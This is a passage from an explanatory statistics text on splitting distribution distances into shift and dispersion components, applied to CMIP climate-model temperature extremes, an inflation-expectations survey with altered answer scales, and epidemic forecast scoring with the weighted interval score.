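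The horizontal position combines the terms for standard deviation and shape, but its sign depends only on which standard deviation is larger, so a difference in shape can look like a difference in spread. In one of the authors' simulations, the reference is a skewed gamma distribution and one model is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The two differ only in shape, yet the model's point lies 0.46 to the left of the centre, the side for narrow models. It is on that side only because the model's sample happened to have a slightly smaller standard deviation than the reference sample.

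If the standard deviations are equal, the definition sets the horizontal position to zero however different the shapes are, a special case that Yang and Chen mention. In an example from Resin and colleagues, two skewed distributions are mirror images of each other with the same mean and standard deviation, and all their central intervals have the same lengths. The target diagram would put their point at the centre, as if they matched perfectly. The interval method gives a plus shift component of 0.25 and a minus shift component of 0.25, because the narrower intervals of F are too high and the wider ones too low. Yang and Chen suggest showing the missing information with the size or colour of the markers, which would solve the problem as long as readers look at more than the markers' positions.

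### No significance test for the separate components

Neither the four components nor the distances themselves can be negative, so when two samples come from the same distribution, random differences between them can only raise these values above zero. When Yang and Chen drew two samples of 1,000 values from the same normal distribution with standard deviation 2, the order-2 Wasserstein distance between them was 0.17. A forecaster who finds a small dispersion component therefore needs to know whether a perfect forecast could have produced it by chance.

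Resin and colleagues (2024) describe the components as descriptive tools and give no test for them. The whole distance is easy to test with a permutation test, which pools the two samples, splits the values at random into two groups, and repeats the split many times to see how large the distance becomes by chance. This works because the values are interchangeable if the two distributions are identical. The hypothesis of no shift is much less specific because it allows the distributions to differ in spread and shape in many ways, so the values are not interchangeable and there is no single situation to simulate. Resin and colleagues see a possible starting point for testing the total dispersion component of the area metric, which can be written as a sum of conditional expectations.

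No test for the separate components appears to have followed, and two later papers deal only with the whole distance. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) analyses bootstrap and permutation tests based on the area metric. *Two-sample test with Wasserstein distance on Gaussian samples* (2026) develops a test for a normal first sample and finds it particularly powerful when the variance increases. Either kind of test could show that a forecast distribution differs from the observations, but a significant result would not establish that both the shift and dispersion components are real.

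## Climate models and European summer heat

A climate model simulates decades of weather from physical equations. A run covering 1979 to 2005 includes a June 1987, but its hot and cool days are unrelated to those Europe had that month, because small differences in the starting state of the atmosphere grow large within a few weeks. The run and the real world share only the outside influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. Virdee, Kazlauskaite and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial and temporal dependence in distribution-based evaluation of CMIP6 daily maximum temperatures*, therefore warn that comparing a model with observations point by point and day by day makes the model look worse than it is. At that scale, most of the mismatch comes from internal variability, the weather fluctuations that would occur even in an unchanging climate.

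A pooled comparison is fairer, because it tests only whether the simulated hot extremes are as high and as variable as the observed ones.

### Fifteen models and two reanalyses

In *Using Proper Divergence Functions to Evaluate Climate Models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl ranked 15 models by how well they reproduce the highest temperature of the year in Europe. They used one run of each model from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres around the world run the same experiments with their own models. They divided the study region into 154 grid boxes, and in each box a model's 30 annual maxima from 1961 to 1990 form one distribution. For the observed distributions, they used two reanalyses, the European ERA-40 and the American NCEP-1, which reconstruct past weather on a grid from historical observations.

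They computed the Cramér distance in each box and averaged it over the boxes. They also computed a simpler measure, the squared difference between the two means, which ranked the models similarly. Three models (ECHAM5/MPI-OM from Germany, GFDL-CM2.1 from the United States and MRI-CGCM2.3.2 from Japan) were about as close to the reanalyses as the reanalyses were to each other. The authors regard this as the best performance one might reasonably hope for. The two reanalyses seemed to disagree most near coasts, especially around the Mediterranean and on the eastern shore of the Baltic.

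The similar rankings suggest that these models differ most in their errors in the mean. The rankings are a poor guide to spread, because the squared difference in means ignores it and the Cramér distance gives it little weight. A model with the right mean but far too much variability could rank well on both lists.

### Why the ranking needs a proper distance

The observed maxima in a grid box are only a sample from the climate that produced them. Let G be the true distribution, and let Ĝₖ be the distribution of k values drawn from it. A distance d is k-proper if, for every F and G,

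$$\mathrm{E}\,d(G,\hat G_k)\le \mathrm{E}\,d(F,\hat G_k)$$

On average, then, the true distribution is at least as close to a sample of k observations as any other distribution. If a distance lacks this property, a modelling group could improve its expected ranking by submitting simulations that it believes to be wrong. A weaker condition, asymptotic propriety, requires the property to hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. Many common distances meet this condition, but a climate record has a fixed length, and it is hard to know whether it is long enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

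Distances derived from proper scores are k-proper for every k. Let s(F, y) be a proper score for a forecast F and an outcome y, and let s(F, G) be its expected value when outcomes come from G. The score divergence is

$$d(F,G)=s(F,G)-s(G,G)$$

which is the average penalty for issuing F when the truth is G. If the sample takes the place of G, this becomes

$$d(F,\hat G_k)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k s(F,y_i)-s(\hat G_k,\hat G_k)$$

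The last term depends only on the observations, so F doesn't affect it. The expected value of the first term is s(F, G), which is lowest when F equals G because the score is proper. The proof assumes that the observations have the same distribution, but they don't have to be independent, which is useful for weather data. The proof also shows that ranking models by the divergence gives the same order as ranking them by average score.

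The Cramér distance is the score divergence of the CRPS, so it is k-proper. For independent observations, the reason is also visible at a single threshold x. The observed share of values at or below x has mean G(x) and variance G(x)(1 − G(x))/k. The expected squared gap between F(x) and that share is the squared gap between F(x) and G(x) plus the variance. Adding up over all thresholds gives

$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{CD}(F,\hat G_k)=\mathrm{CD}(F,G)+\frac1k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}G(x)\big(1-G(x)\big)\,dx$$

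Sampling noise therefore adds the same expected amount to every model's distance, whatever the model's own distribution.

The area metric uses absolute gaps, and the expected absolute gap is smallest at the median of the observed share, not its mean. With only one observation, the metric therefore favours a forecast of a single value, the median of G.

The paper's example uses an observation drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is the true uniform distribution and the observation is y, the area between the cumulative curves is y²/2 + (1 − y)²/2, which averages 1/3. If the forecast is the single value 1/2, the area is the distance from y to 1/2, which averages 1/4. The Cramér distances in the table are calculated from the same setup.

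| Forecast | Expected area metric | Expected Cramér distance |
|---|---|---|
| True uniform distribution | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Single value at 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For larger samples, the authors tried a forecast that gives equal probability to the k values 1/(k + 1), 2/(k + 1), and so on up to k/(k + 1), which are the average positions of k sorted observations. In simulations, this forecast had a lower expected area metric than the true distribution for k up to 25, so the authors suggested that the area metric encourages under-dispersed simulations. The variance of the forecast is (k − 1)/(k + 1) times the true variance, which is 0% for one observation, 82% for ten and 92% for 25. The area metric's bias toward narrow forecasts is therefore severe for daily forecasts with one outcome each, but slight for a climate record with dozens of values.

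The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, can favour forecasts that are too wide. For one observation drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected distance is 3/4 for the true distribution but only 1/2 for a forecast that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and which the climate physicist Tim Palmer suggested for climate models, can also favour a wrong forecast. If an event has a 25% chance, a forecast of 10% has a lower expected Hellinger distance than the true 25% for samples of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations.

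A proper distance can still be uninformative. The squared difference in means is k-proper for every k, yet it can't distinguish between two models with the same mean and very different extremes. The authors prefer the Cramér distance because it is proper, responds to the whole distribution, is measured in degrees, and reduces to the absolute error when both distributions are single values. They know of no other distance for real-valued quantities with all of these properties.

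### Shift and dispersion in 29 models

In *Evaluation of CMIP5 and CMIP6 simulations of historical surface air temperature extremes* (2020), Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues applied the Cramér distance to two newer generations of models. They compared the models' monthly maximum and minimum temperatures over Europe and North America with observation-based data and reanalyses. The result was again a ranking, which did not show whether a given model was too hot, too cool or too variable.

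Resin and colleagues revisited one part of this evaluation and split the distances into components. They compared the highest temperature of each June, July and August from 1979 to 2005 in 29 CMIP5 models with observations from HadEX2, a dataset of temperature and rainfall extremes built from weather stations. Each of the 136 European land cells spans 3.75° of longitude and 2.5° of latitude, or about 280 km each way at the latitude of Vienna. A complete record has 81 observed values per cell, one for each of the three months in 27 summers. The recalculated Cramér distances agreed with the original ones except for MIROC5 and MIROC-ESM-CHEM, and Resin and colleagues could not find the reason for the difference.

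They decomposed the area metric and the Cramér distance in every cell and then averaged each component over the cells. For most models, one shift component is clearly larger than the other, so the model's maxima are biased in one direction across much of Europe, upward for some models and downward for others. The dispersion components show that, across the models, the simulated maxima are consistently more dispersed than the HadEX2 maxima. Disagreement between models partly caused the over-dispersion in the pooled climate ensemble of Landsberg and colleagues, but it can't be the cause here because each model has its own distribution.

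The choice of distance changes how some models rank. HadCM3 ranks considerably worse by the area metric, in which it has a large dispersion component, than by the Cramér distance. HadGEM2-CC and CCSM4 rank fourth and sixth by the area metric and swap places under the Cramér distance. Resin and colleagues attribute these changes to the dispersion components, which make up a substantial part of the area metric for some models but are largely negligible in the Cramér distance.

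HadCM3's better rank under the Cramér distance is therefore no evidence that its spread is acceptable. Whether the spread matters depends on what the model is used for. Suppose that monthly maxima follow a normal distribution and a model has the right mean but a standard deviation that is 20% too large. A temperature at least two observed standard deviations above the mean would occur in 2.3% of real months and 4.8% of simulated ones. Using this model to estimate how often dangerous heat occurs would give about double the true figure, even though the model's Cramér distance would be tiny.

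Virdee and colleagues found similar results when they compared daily maximum temperatures from five CMIP6 models with a reanalysis for 1980 to 2014, using the Cramér, Wasserstein and Hellinger distances. Around the Mediterranean, temperatures from the model MRI-ESM2-0 were far too skewed, but the model scored relatively well on all three distances. They conclude that these distances depend mainly on how well a model matches the mean and only weakly on errors in the tails. Even if the Cramér distance ranks models fairly, it may therefore be a poor check on the upper tail, which matters most for heat risk.

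### Opposite biases in different places

HadGEM2-ES is an exception to the pattern of one dominant shift, as its upward and downward shift components are about the same size. Resin and colleagues found that this is because the model is too hot in some cells and too cool in others, although both components can also be positive in a single cell. In their two example cells, only the upward component is above zero in the first, and only the downward component is above zero in the second.

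Such a model's average bias over Europe could be close to zero because positive and negative errors cancel. Averaging the components avoids this problem because none of them can be negative in any cell, but only if the decomposition is done in each cell before averaging.

Suppose that all distributions are normal and that temperatures are measured from each cell's observed mean, in units of the observed standard deviation. Suppose also that a model's mean is too high by 1 in half the cells and too low by 1 in the other half, and that its standard deviation is 1.2 everywhere instead of 1. The two ways of computing the area metric's components then give very different results.

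| Procedure | Upward shift | Downward shift | Plus dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose in each cell, then average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Pool the values from all cells, then decompose | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

The pooled version does not show the biases and triples the apparent over-dispersion, for the same reason that the mean-biased forecaster's pool was too wide.

Resin and colleagues avoided this problem in space, but it can still occur in time. Each cell's distribution combines June, July and August. If a model is too cool in June and too hot in August, its combined distribution is too wide even if the spread within each month is right. A separate decomposition for each month would prevent this, but each distribution would then have only 27 observed values instead of 81.

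Virdee and colleagues similarly found that the size of the area matters. They divided eleven regions of the world into blocks and computed the distances for increasingly large blocks. Around the Mediterranean, the Wasserstein and Cramér distances fell as the blocks grew and levelled off for most models at widths of 10° to 15°. Virdee and colleagues interpret this as the scale at which the climate emerges from internal variability, and they caution against using models for finer detail than an evaluation can support. Opposite local biases that offset each other within larger blocks could also explain at least part of the fall. Even a cell one degree wide holds nearly 13,000 daily values over 35 years, so chance is unlikely to account for all of the mismatch at small scales.

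Larger areas don't always give smaller distances. When Virdee and colleagues expanded a block outwards from the centre of southern South America, the distances for some models began to rise once the block was 5° to 10° wide. These models performed very differently over land and ocean, and the growing block mixed the two. When they separated land from ocean, the distances generally fell smoothly as the block grew.

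### How much of the over-dispersion is real

The 29 models are consistently over-dispersed, perhaps because the summers they produce vary too much. But a short record, the way HadEX2 turns station readings into grid values, or a peculiarity of that dataset could also contribute.

Sampling noise makes the expected area metric positive even for a perfect model, whose true distance is zero. If the model's 81 maxima in a cell and the 81 observed maxima are independent draws from the same normal distribution, large-sample formulas for quantiles give an expected value of about 0.20 standard deviations. Dispersion accounts for somewhat more than half of this, with about 0.06 in each of the plus and minus components. Averaging over 136 cells doesn't remove these amounts.

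For a perfect model and samples of equal size, however, noise gives the plus and minus components the same expected size, because swapping the two samples swaps the components. If the model's distribution came from many more values than the observed one, the observed distribution would look slightly narrower on average, but with 81 observations the effect is only about 1%. Independent noise in each cell could therefore produce dispersion components of both signs but not a consistent excess of plus over minus.

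The noise is correlated between models because all 29 are compared with the same 27 summers. If those summers varied less than is typical of their climate, every model would look too wide, including a perfect one. In the area metric, subtracting the minus dispersion component from the plus component gives the model's average distance from its median, less the same average for the observations. With 81 independent normal values, the observed average has a standard error of about 8%. If the three months of each summer are so closely related that they count as one value, this rises to about 15%. Heatwaves also cover many cells at once, so averaging over the map removes only part of this error.

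All 29 models are compared with the same reference, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would be. An unusually uniform run of summers in that reference could make all the models look somewhat over-dispersed, but it could not explain why some have much larger dispersion components than others. The evidence that HadCM3's spread is too large is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models in general are over-dispersed.

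Noise of this size can hide an error in spread when the Cramér distance is used. A perfect model with 81 values has an expected Cramér distance of 0.014 standard deviations from 81 observations. If the model's standard deviation were 20% too large, that would add only about 0.005. This is another reason to base conclusions about spread on the area metric, even though the Cramér distance is better for ranking.

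The way HadEX2 is built introduces a different kind of error, which a longer record would not reduce. The dataset uses about 7,400 temperature stations worldwide, according to the Met Office Hadley Centre. The Climate Data Guide's *HadEX2* states that extremes are computed at each station first and then combined across stations, with weights that depend on distance and direction. Climate scientists usually compute a model's monthly maximum in the opposite order. The model produces one temperature per grid cell for each day, and the maximum is the highest of these.

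The order of averaging and taking maxima affects the distribution's location. Suppose that one station in a cell reaches 34 °C on Monday and 30 °C on Thursday, while another reaches 30 °C on Monday and 34 °C on Thursday. The average of the two station maxima is 34 °C, but the average temperature of the cell never rises above 32 °C. If a model's grid temperature represents an average over the cell, a perfect model would seem too cool. This could make a downward shift look larger than it is and an upward shift look smaller.

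The way HadEX2 combines stations can make the models' spread look too wide or too narrow. A weighted average of several stations varies less than a single station. For five equally weighted stations whose maxima have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the average is 8% lower. A model's grid temperature is also an average, so the models would look too wide only if HadEX2 smooths more than they do, for example by drawing on stations far outside the cell. Where stations are scarce, a HadEX2 value may depend mostly on one of them and vary more than a true cell average, which would make the models look too narrow.

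The details of the gridding matter most for individual grid boxes, the scale of this evaluation. Dunn, Donat and Alexander (2014), in *Investigating uncertainties in global gridded datasets of climate extremes*, varied the choices made in building such datasets, focusing on HadEX2. Most changes to individual parameters made little difference. The values in individual grid boxes depended most on the gridding method and on the number of stations required in or around a box.

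Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues found that their evaluation was robust to changes in the grid resolution. This supports the ranking of the models but can't rule out a problem with the spread of the observations. All 29 models are compared with HadEX2, so if it is too smooth, they could all look over-dispersed while their order stays much the same.

A model's evaluation depends heavily on the reference dataset. *Evaluation of CMIP6 simulations of temperature extremes using proper evaluation methods* (Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and Haugen, 2020), a conference summary of the same project, reports that several models matched HadEX2 about as well as a reanalysis did. The distance between these models and HadEX2 is about the same as the distance between two estimates of the real weather, so it can't safely be counted as model error.

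In a later summary, *Evaluating temperature extremes in CMIP6 simulations using statistically proper evaluation methods*, Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues (2021) add that the models were generally closer to the reanalysis ERA5 than to HadEX2. The newer CMIP6 models agreed better with ERA5 than the CMIP5 models did, with a few exceptions, but there was no notable difference between the generations when compared with HadEX2. Model rankings also varied by region, by season, and between maxima and minima.

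The closer match with ERA5 doesn't prove that ERA5 is the better reference. A reanalysis combines observations with a weather model, so its maxima, like those of a climate model, come from temperatures on a grid. It may also share some errors with climate models. Virdee and colleagues warn that reanalyses probably share errors that particularly affect extremes, although they consider daily maximum temperature relatively well represented.

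None of these comparisons shows whether the models are over-dispersed, because they use whole Cramér distances, which respond mostly to location. Resin and colleagues decomposed only the comparison with HadEX2. The most direct check would be to decompose the area metric between each model and ERA5, and between ERA5 and HadEX2. If ERA5 were also wider than HadEX2 by a similar amount, HadEX2 would probably be too narrow. If the models were wider than both, the models would more likely be at fault. A successor dataset, HadEX3, extends to 2018 and would allow the same test with more summers. The direction of the bias is well supported for models with a large shift component, but until someone does these decompositions, the claim that the models are over-dispersed in general depends on one dataset and 27 summers.

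### What a rank histogram could add

A single climate model run provides no ensemble for each month, but each of the 81 observed maxima in a cell can still be ranked among all the model's values. Because the model's distribution is the same for every observation, a histogram of these ranks would test the same thing as the pooled distance, but it could also show the form of the error. If a model's distribution is too wide only at the hot end, the highest ranks would be nearly empty and the lowest would fill normally. If it is too wide only at the cool end, the lowest ranks would be nearly empty and the highest would fill normally. The dispersion component can be the same in both cases, but only the first model exaggerates extreme heat.

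A histogram for one cell would be rough, because each of ten bins would hold about eight observations, give or take nearly three by chance. Combining the cells would give a smoother histogram, but a misleading one for a model like HadGEM2-ES. In the example with opposite biases, each outer bin of the combined histogram holds 15% of the observations, compared with 10% in a flat histogram, and the two middle bins together hold 15% instead of 20%. This U-shape suggests under-dispersion, as it did for the mean-biased forecaster, although the model's standard deviation is 20% too large in every cell.

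Forecasters can address this problem by using separate histograms for different parts of a region. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) does this for places above and below an elevation of 200 metres, citing Hamill's warning that a single histogram for a whole region can hide conditional biases. This helps only if the bias has opposite signs on the two sides of the dividing line. For HadGEM2-ES, a map of the two shift components would show where to divide the region.

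A rank histogram is more informative if a modelling centre runs the same model many times from different starting states, with the same greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions in each run. The runs then form an ensemble for each year, and the observed value for that year can be ranked among them. The simulated weather still doesn't match the observed weather, but the comparison accounts for the warming up to that year. The ranks can therefore distinguish a model that warms too quickly, for which the observations drift towards low ranks over time, from one whose temperatures vary too much from year to year. A single pooled distribution for 27 summers mixes these two errors.

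*Better yet simpler model evaluation* (2021) illustrates this approach with synthetic ensembles of global mean temperature that differ in variability and include a warming trend after 1900. Alongside each rank histogram, it gives the share of observations inside the ensemble's central 75% range and the shares above the highest member and below the lowest.

Suarez-Gutierrez, Milinski and Maher (2021), in *Exploiting large ensembles for a better yet simpler climate model evaluation*, applied the method to real models and found no systematic error in the variability of global mean temperature. The models did overestimate variability over some land areas, such as the Amazon and South Asia, and over high-latitude oceans. This makes it more plausible that the 29 models vary too much, but the named regions are outside Europe, and the study examined surface temperature in general rather than monthly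 maxima.

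## A household inflation survey with known changes to the questions

Nobody knows how wide the distributions of the 29 climate models should be, so there is no correct value to compare their dispersion components with. A survey experiment comes closer to providing one. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) asked Americans the same inflation question on answer scales moved or stretched by known amounts. If people's answers follow the scale, moving it should produce mainly a shift component, and stretching it mainly a dispersion component.

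### The experiment

The baseline question comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations. Respondents give the percent chance that inflation over the next 12 months will fall into each of ten bins. The edges are at −12, −8, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12%, and the two outer bins are open-ended. Becker and colleagues moved all the edges up or down by 4 or 12 percentage points, or multiplied them by 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. In four further versions, they merged or split the bins near zero. Before collecting any data, they registered their hypotheses that answers would move with the scale and widen or narrow with it.

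The survey ran on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, from 17 to 19 December 2021, when US inflation was about 7%. The researchers analysed 1,279 of the 1,301 people who finished. Most of those they excluded had given probabilities that did not add up to 100. Each person saw one of the 13 versions, chosen at random, so about 100 people saw each version.

Respondents' answers shifted with the scale. On average, they gave deflation a probability of 9% on the baseline scale, 36% on the scale moved down by 12 points and 3% on the scale moved up by 12. They also used about six bins whether the bins were wide or narrow, so wider bins led to wider distributions. But moving the scale did not significantly change the single best guess they gave afterwards. The scale seems to have changed the distributions people wrote down more than the inflation they expected.

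The effect also appeared outside the online sample. Germany's central bank tested a scale shifted up by 4 points in its household survey in June 2022, and the average probability of deflation fell from 7.1% to 3.7%. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) found that American households also give different inflation distributions when a question uses scenarios instead of bins. Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn in *Measuring inflation expectations*, the published version of the experiment, that the scale can create spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

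### Computing a distance from ten bins

Resin and colleagues averaged the answers on each scale into one distribution and compared it with the average for the baseline scale. The width of each averaged distribution therefore reflects disagreement between respondents as well as each person's own uncertainty.

Adding up the bin probabilities gives the cumulative distribution function only at the bin edges. Between the edges, Resin and colleagues draw straight lines, which spreads each bin's probability evenly over the bin. This isn't possible for the open bins, which have no outer edge, so Resin and colleagues end both distributions at the outermost edge found on either scale.

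On the scale moved down by 12 points, for example, the top bin starts at 0%, while the baseline's top bin starts at 12%. Both distributions therefore end at 12%. The lowered scale's probability above 0% is spread evenly between 0 and 12%, and the baseline's probability above 12% is placed at exactly 12%. The paper calls this conservative because it avoids adding distance in tails that the survey did not measure.

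The baseline distribution therefore varies between comparisons. Its probability above 12% is placed at 12% in the comparison with the lowered scale, but spread between 12 and 48% in the comparison with the scale stretched by a factor of 4, so small differences between the totals for different scales mean little.

The rule for open bins can affect the estimated mean and standard deviation more than the answers do. Becker and colleagues consider a hypothetical respondent whose belief is a normal distribution with mean 8% and standard deviation 2%. On the scale moved down by 12 points, nearly all of this belief falls into the top bin. They treat an open bin as twice as wide as its neighbour, so this one runs from 0 to 8%. One of their methods places all of the bin's probability at its midpoint, which gives a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.03%, far below the respondent's actual 2%.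 Under the rule of Resin and colleagues, the mean would be 6% and the standard deviation 3.5%, which is much too high.

Ordinary surveys also have this problem when inflation is high. In the New York survey, the top bin held less than 7% of the probability on average between 2017 and 2019, but more than 20% in March 2022. Becker and colleagues suggest centring each person's scale on their own best guess, which would keep most of the probability out of the open bins.

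### Eight scales compared with the baseline

The table gives the results of Resin and colleagues, with the altered scale as F and the baseline as G. "Up" and "wider" are the plus components, and "down" and "narrower" are the minus components. The table omits components equal to zero.

| Change to the scale | Area metric | Shift | Dispersion | Cramér distance | Shift | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
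| Down 12 points | 4.556 | 1.823 down | 2.733 wider | 0.820 | 0.534 down | 0.286 wider |
| Down 4 points | 1.222 | 0.743 down | 0.443 wider, 0.037 narrower | 0.081 | 0.070 down | 0.011 wider |
| Up 4 points | 0.996 | 0.649 up | 0.118 wider, 0.228 narrower | 0.068 | 0.060 up | 0.001 wider, 0.007 narrower |
| Up 12 points | 2.025 | 1.626 up | 0.303 wider, 0.096 narrower | 0.206 | 0.198 up | 0.008 wider, 0.001 narrower |
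| Multiplied by 0.25 | 1.344 | 0.842 down | 0.051 wider, 0.451 narrower | 0.123 | 0.108 down | 0.001 wider, 0.015 narrower |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.079 down | 0.780 narrower | 0.050 | 0.017 down | 0.033 narrower |
| Multiplied by 2 | 2.442 | 0.097 up | 2.345 wider | 0.149 | 0.007 up | 0.142 wider |
| Multiplied by 4 | 5.060 | 0.358 up | 4.702 wider | 0.488 | 0.120 up | 0.368 wider |

For all four moved scales, the shift component is entirely in the right direction. For all four stretched or compressed scales, the dispersion component mainly has the right sign. In the area metric, the intended component is also the largest for six of the eight scales. The exceptions are the scale moved down by 12 points, where dispersion exceeds shift, and the scale multiplied by 0.25, where shift exceeds dispersion. The Cramér distance gives less weight to spread, so its only exception is the scale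 multiplied by 0.25.

Some of the small components could be due to chance. Respondents' mean forecasts on the baseline scale had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 people would have a standard error of about 0.5 points even if both groups saw the same scale. The dispersion components for the scale that was moved up by 4 points are well below that. A simple permutation test would not settle whether chance explains these components, or even the whole distance, because people whom the scale didn't influence would still fill in different bins on different scales, so their answers aren't interchangeable.

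### What the open bins produce on their own

Resin and colleagues attribute the unexpected components to truncated scales at a time of high inflation. The last closed bin ended below many of the inflation rates that people thought likely. The truncation may have produced the unexpected components either by changing people's answers or by distorting the distances computed from them.

A calculation can separate the scale's influence on respondents from the effect of the bins themselves. Suppose the scale influences nobody and the average belief is a normal distribution with mean 6% and standard deviation 5%. This distribution assigns 12% probability to deflation, 32% to the range from −4 to 4% and 65% to the range from −8 to 8%, while the baseline respondents gave 9, 34 and 68%. If we sort this one belief into the bins of each scale and apply the same rule for open bins, the resulting components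 come only from the bins.

| Change to the scale | Area metric components from the survey | Components if the scale influenced nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Down 12 points | 1.82 down, 2.73 wider | 0.55 down, 0.02 wider, 0.18 narrower |
| Up 12 points | 1.63 up, 0.30 wider, 0.10 narrower | 0.85 down |
| Multiplied by 0.25 | 0.84 down, 0.05 wider, 0.45 narrower | 0.07 down, 0.07 wider, 0.29 narrower |
| Multiplied by 4 | 0.36 up, 4.70 wider | 0.39 down, 0.35 wider, 1.37 narrower |

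The bins alone can produce sizeable components, but they don't explain the main results. On the scale moved up by 12 points, the bins alone would make answers look lower, so people's answers probably moved up by more than the survey shows. On the scale multiplied by 4, the bins alone would make answers look narrower, so the answers probably also widened by more than the survey shows.

The minus dispersion on the compressed scales is weaker evidence. With a factor of 0.25, the bins alone could account for more than half of it. With a factor of 0.5, they would produce about 0.28 of the 0.78. Becker and colleagues also tested for changes without assuming anything about the open bins, by comparing the probability people gave to a range that closed bins cover on both scales. With a factor of 0.5, the probability of inflation between −4 and 4% rose only from 34 to 36%, which was not significant.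 But that range is poorly suited to detecting narrowing, because most people expected inflation above 4%.

### Why a lowered scale looked wider

When the scale was moved down by 12 points, the change in bins alone would have made the distribution slightly narrower, not wider, so the answers themselves must have changed. The 25% quantile shows this without any assumption about the open bins, since it lies between 2 and 4% on the baseline scale and below zero on the lowered scale.

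Much of the extra width comes from disagreement between respondents. The standard deviation of their mean forecasts rose from 3.6 to 5.7 points. The average width of individual forecasts fell from 3.8 to 3.4 by the midpoint method but rose from 3.1 to 3.8 when the researchers fitted smooth curves, so it is unclear whether individuals became less certain. Nineteen of the 99 respondents put all their probability into one bin, compared with one of 101 on the baseline scale. Some people apparently still expected positive inflation, for which the scale had only one bin, while others spread their answers across the nine bins for deflation. Pooling the two groups gives a wide distribution, much as pooling climate models with different biases does.

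The open bin at the top of the distribution held 64% of the probability, and the survey data do not show where in that bin people meant to put it. Resin and colleagues spread this probability over values up to 12%, which keeps the upper quantiles high while the lower ones fall. This widens the central intervals, so it counts as dispersion. If the bin ended at 8%, as it does under the width rule of Becker and colleagues, the area metric would split into roughly 4.3 for shift and 1.6 for dispersion.

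The decomposition was therefore correct for the distributions it was given, and people's answers did change. But the finding that dispersion exceeds shift depends on the assumed endpoint of the open bin. When one open bin holds more than half of the probability, it is safer to report the components under several rules for setting that endpoint than under one.

### Why a compressed scale looked lower

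The scale multiplied by 0.25 has closed bins only from −3 to 3%, far below the inflation rate at the time. Its downward shift makes up 63% of the area metric and 88% of the Cramér distance. The bins alone would produce a shift of only 0.07, so nearly all of the 0.84 shift reflects a real change in the answers. In the closed bins, the average probability of inflation between −2 and 2% doubled from 13 to 26%, which confirms this change.

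The shift is less surprising given that the researchers compressed the scale towards zero, while people expected inflation of around 6%. If people had followed the scale completely, all their values would have shrunk by a factor of four, and a distribution with mean 6% and standard deviation 5% would have become one with mean 1.5% and standard deviation 1.25%. That is a large change in both location and spread. The registered hypothesis concerned only spread, but the decomposition correctly detected both changes. To test only the dispersion component, the researchers would have had to compress the scale around the inflation rate that people expected.

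Stretching the scale away from zero should likewise raise the answers, and both stretched scales do have a small upward shift. With a factor of 4, however, the shift component understates the rise. The average mean forecast, calculated from the fitted curves, rose from 5.6% to 11.0%, but the shift component is only 0.358 because most of the central intervals grew at both ends, which counts as dispersion.

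### A change in answers is not an error about inflation

The experiment shows that the components respond to a known change in forecasts. It can't show that households were biased or too uncertain about inflation, because it compares their forecasts with another group's forecasts. The baseline answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since the baseline scale presumably influences people too. A plus dispersion component here means only that answers were wider than those given on the New York scale.

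All 1,279 respondents were forecasting inflation over the same 12 months, so every forecast would be compared with the same inflation figure, and one outcome can't establish a systematic error. Testing for bias or over-dispersion would require running the same survey for many years on an unchanged scale.

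## Epidemic forecasts: one observation for each forecast

Epidemic forecasters get new outcomes every week from dozens of places, whereas the outcome of a one-year inflation forecast is known only after a year. Evaluators compare each epidemic forecast with its outcome, so the reference G is a single number instead of a distribution, and the Cramér distance equals the CRPS. The distance still splits into shift and dispersion components, but a positive dispersion component no longer means the forecast is too wide.

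### How forecast hubs collect and score quantiles

A forecast hub gathers forecasts of the same quantities from many teams in a common format, which makes them easy to score and combine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for each forecast: the median and both ends of 11 central intervals, with coverages of 10%, 20%, ..., 90%, 95% and 98%.

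The CDC's influenza forecasting contest, FluSight, previously asked for probabilities in fixed bins. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain that sensible bins are hard to define in an acute outbreak, when outcomes vary greatly between places and weeks. Quantiles avoid this problem. By the 2024–25 season, FluSight was using the same 23 quantile levels, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*.

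For a central interval from l to u with coverage α, the interval score of an outcome y is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(F,y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{1-\alpha}[l-y]_++\frac{2}{1-\alpha}[y-u]_+$$

Bracher and colleagues write α for the probability outside the interval. The first term is the width, and the other two are penalties for outcomes below and above the interval. When the outcome falls outside an 80% interval, each unit of distance from the interval adds as much to the score as ten units of width. For a 98% interval, each unit adds as much as a hundred units of width.

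The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m:

$$\mathrm{WIS}(F,y)=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right)$$

The weights cancel the factors in front of the penalties, so the score is the sum of three simple parts:

$$\mathrm{Dispersion}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-\alpha_k}{2}(u_k-l_k)$$

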